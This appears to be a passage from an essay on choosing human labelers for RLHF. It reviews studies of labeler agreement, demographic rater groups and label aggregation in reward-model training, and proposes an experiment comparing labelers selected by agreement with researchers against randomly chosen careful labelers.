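Google researchers Gooding and Mansoor came closer to a controlled test in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the 2020 summarization data: the pairs on which labelers agreed most, the pairs on which they agreed least, a mixture of agreement levels, and a random selection. Labelers split 11 to 11 on one low-agreement pair, about a road trip, while all 22 preferred the same summary in a high-agreement pair, about dating a married man.

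The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model on 1,267 randomly chosen test pairs, and the low-agreement set the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. A correlation of 1 means that the model ranked the summaries exactly as the experts did, and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated. These are the results for the most accurate version of each model:

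| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The high-agreement set taught the model to recognize factual consistency but was less useful for coherence and relevance. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that pairs with an obvious winner may teach superficial features, and that models need harder pairs to learn the rest. This fits the 2020 finding that low-confidence labels were worth keeping.

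Gooding and Mansoor say that the mixed and random sets had similar levels of agreement, yet the sets' correlations for factual consistency were 0.35 and 0.69. Much of the variation in the correlations may therefore come from which 2,000 pairs were in each set. The poor result for the low-agreement set is more convincing but also less surprising, since a label from an evenly split vote is close to random.

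The study also selected pairs by how much labelers agreed with one another. A developer who selects labelers by their agreement with researchers would still train on hard pairs, but with fewer dissenting opinions about them.

A more recent experiment did select raters by demographic group. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. They trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups and repeated each comparison with seven starting models. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, scored the results.

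Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. All three differences were statistically significant. The choice of who supplies the labels can therefore change a model's behavior, at least modestly.

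The direction of these differences is harder to interpret. Black participants rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the two groups may have meant different things by the term. A model trained to suit one group could then score lower because GPT-4o-mini used a standard closer to the other's. Ali and colleagues found 85 percent agreement between its scores and those of human experts, but the experts may also have used a standard closer to one group's.

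How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Labels used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 points |
| Average rating for each answer | 22.9 points |
| Majority rating | 15.8 points |
| One person's rating | 14.6 points |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 points |

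Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. The amount of data could explain part of the pattern, since raters disagreed about 85 percent of the answers and requiring full agreement would have left only about 260 of the 1,761. But averaging did much better than majority voting, even though both produce one label per answer. This is probably because an average reflects strong minority objections that a majority vote discards. The measure also favors methods that preserve such objections, because it counts any fall in toxicity as an improvement, even if the answers become less useful.

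Selecting labelers by agreement with researchers could change the trained model more than selecting them by demographic group. People within each of Ali and colleagues' groups disagreed a good deal, with chance-corrected agreement on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44, so a test of judgment could separate people more sharply than gender or politics does. But the effect could be smaller if the test mainly removed careless people, whose mistakes would have averaged out anyway.

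No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare models trained on labels from people who passed a test of agreement with researchers to models trained on labels from people who failed it. Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out inconsistent labelers but didn't train a reward model on the remaining labels.

The early results may also be a poor guide to current models. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, and that only the highest-quality labels can improve them further. If so, noisy labels that helped in 2020 might now add little or do harm. This strengthens the case for selecting labelers carefully, but not necessarily for selecting them by agreement with researchers. For a question about tenancy law, the best labels might come from housing advisers who disagree with the researchers.

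Developers could test this directly with existing methods. They could have every candidate label the same few thousand pairs, repeating some to identify careless candidates without using the researchers' answers. They could then train one reward model on labels from the candidates who agreed most with researchers, and another on labels from an equal number chosen at random from the careful candidates. After counting how often the two reward models rank a pair differently, they could train an assistant with each and ask people outside both groups to compare the assistants on questions where their answers differ.
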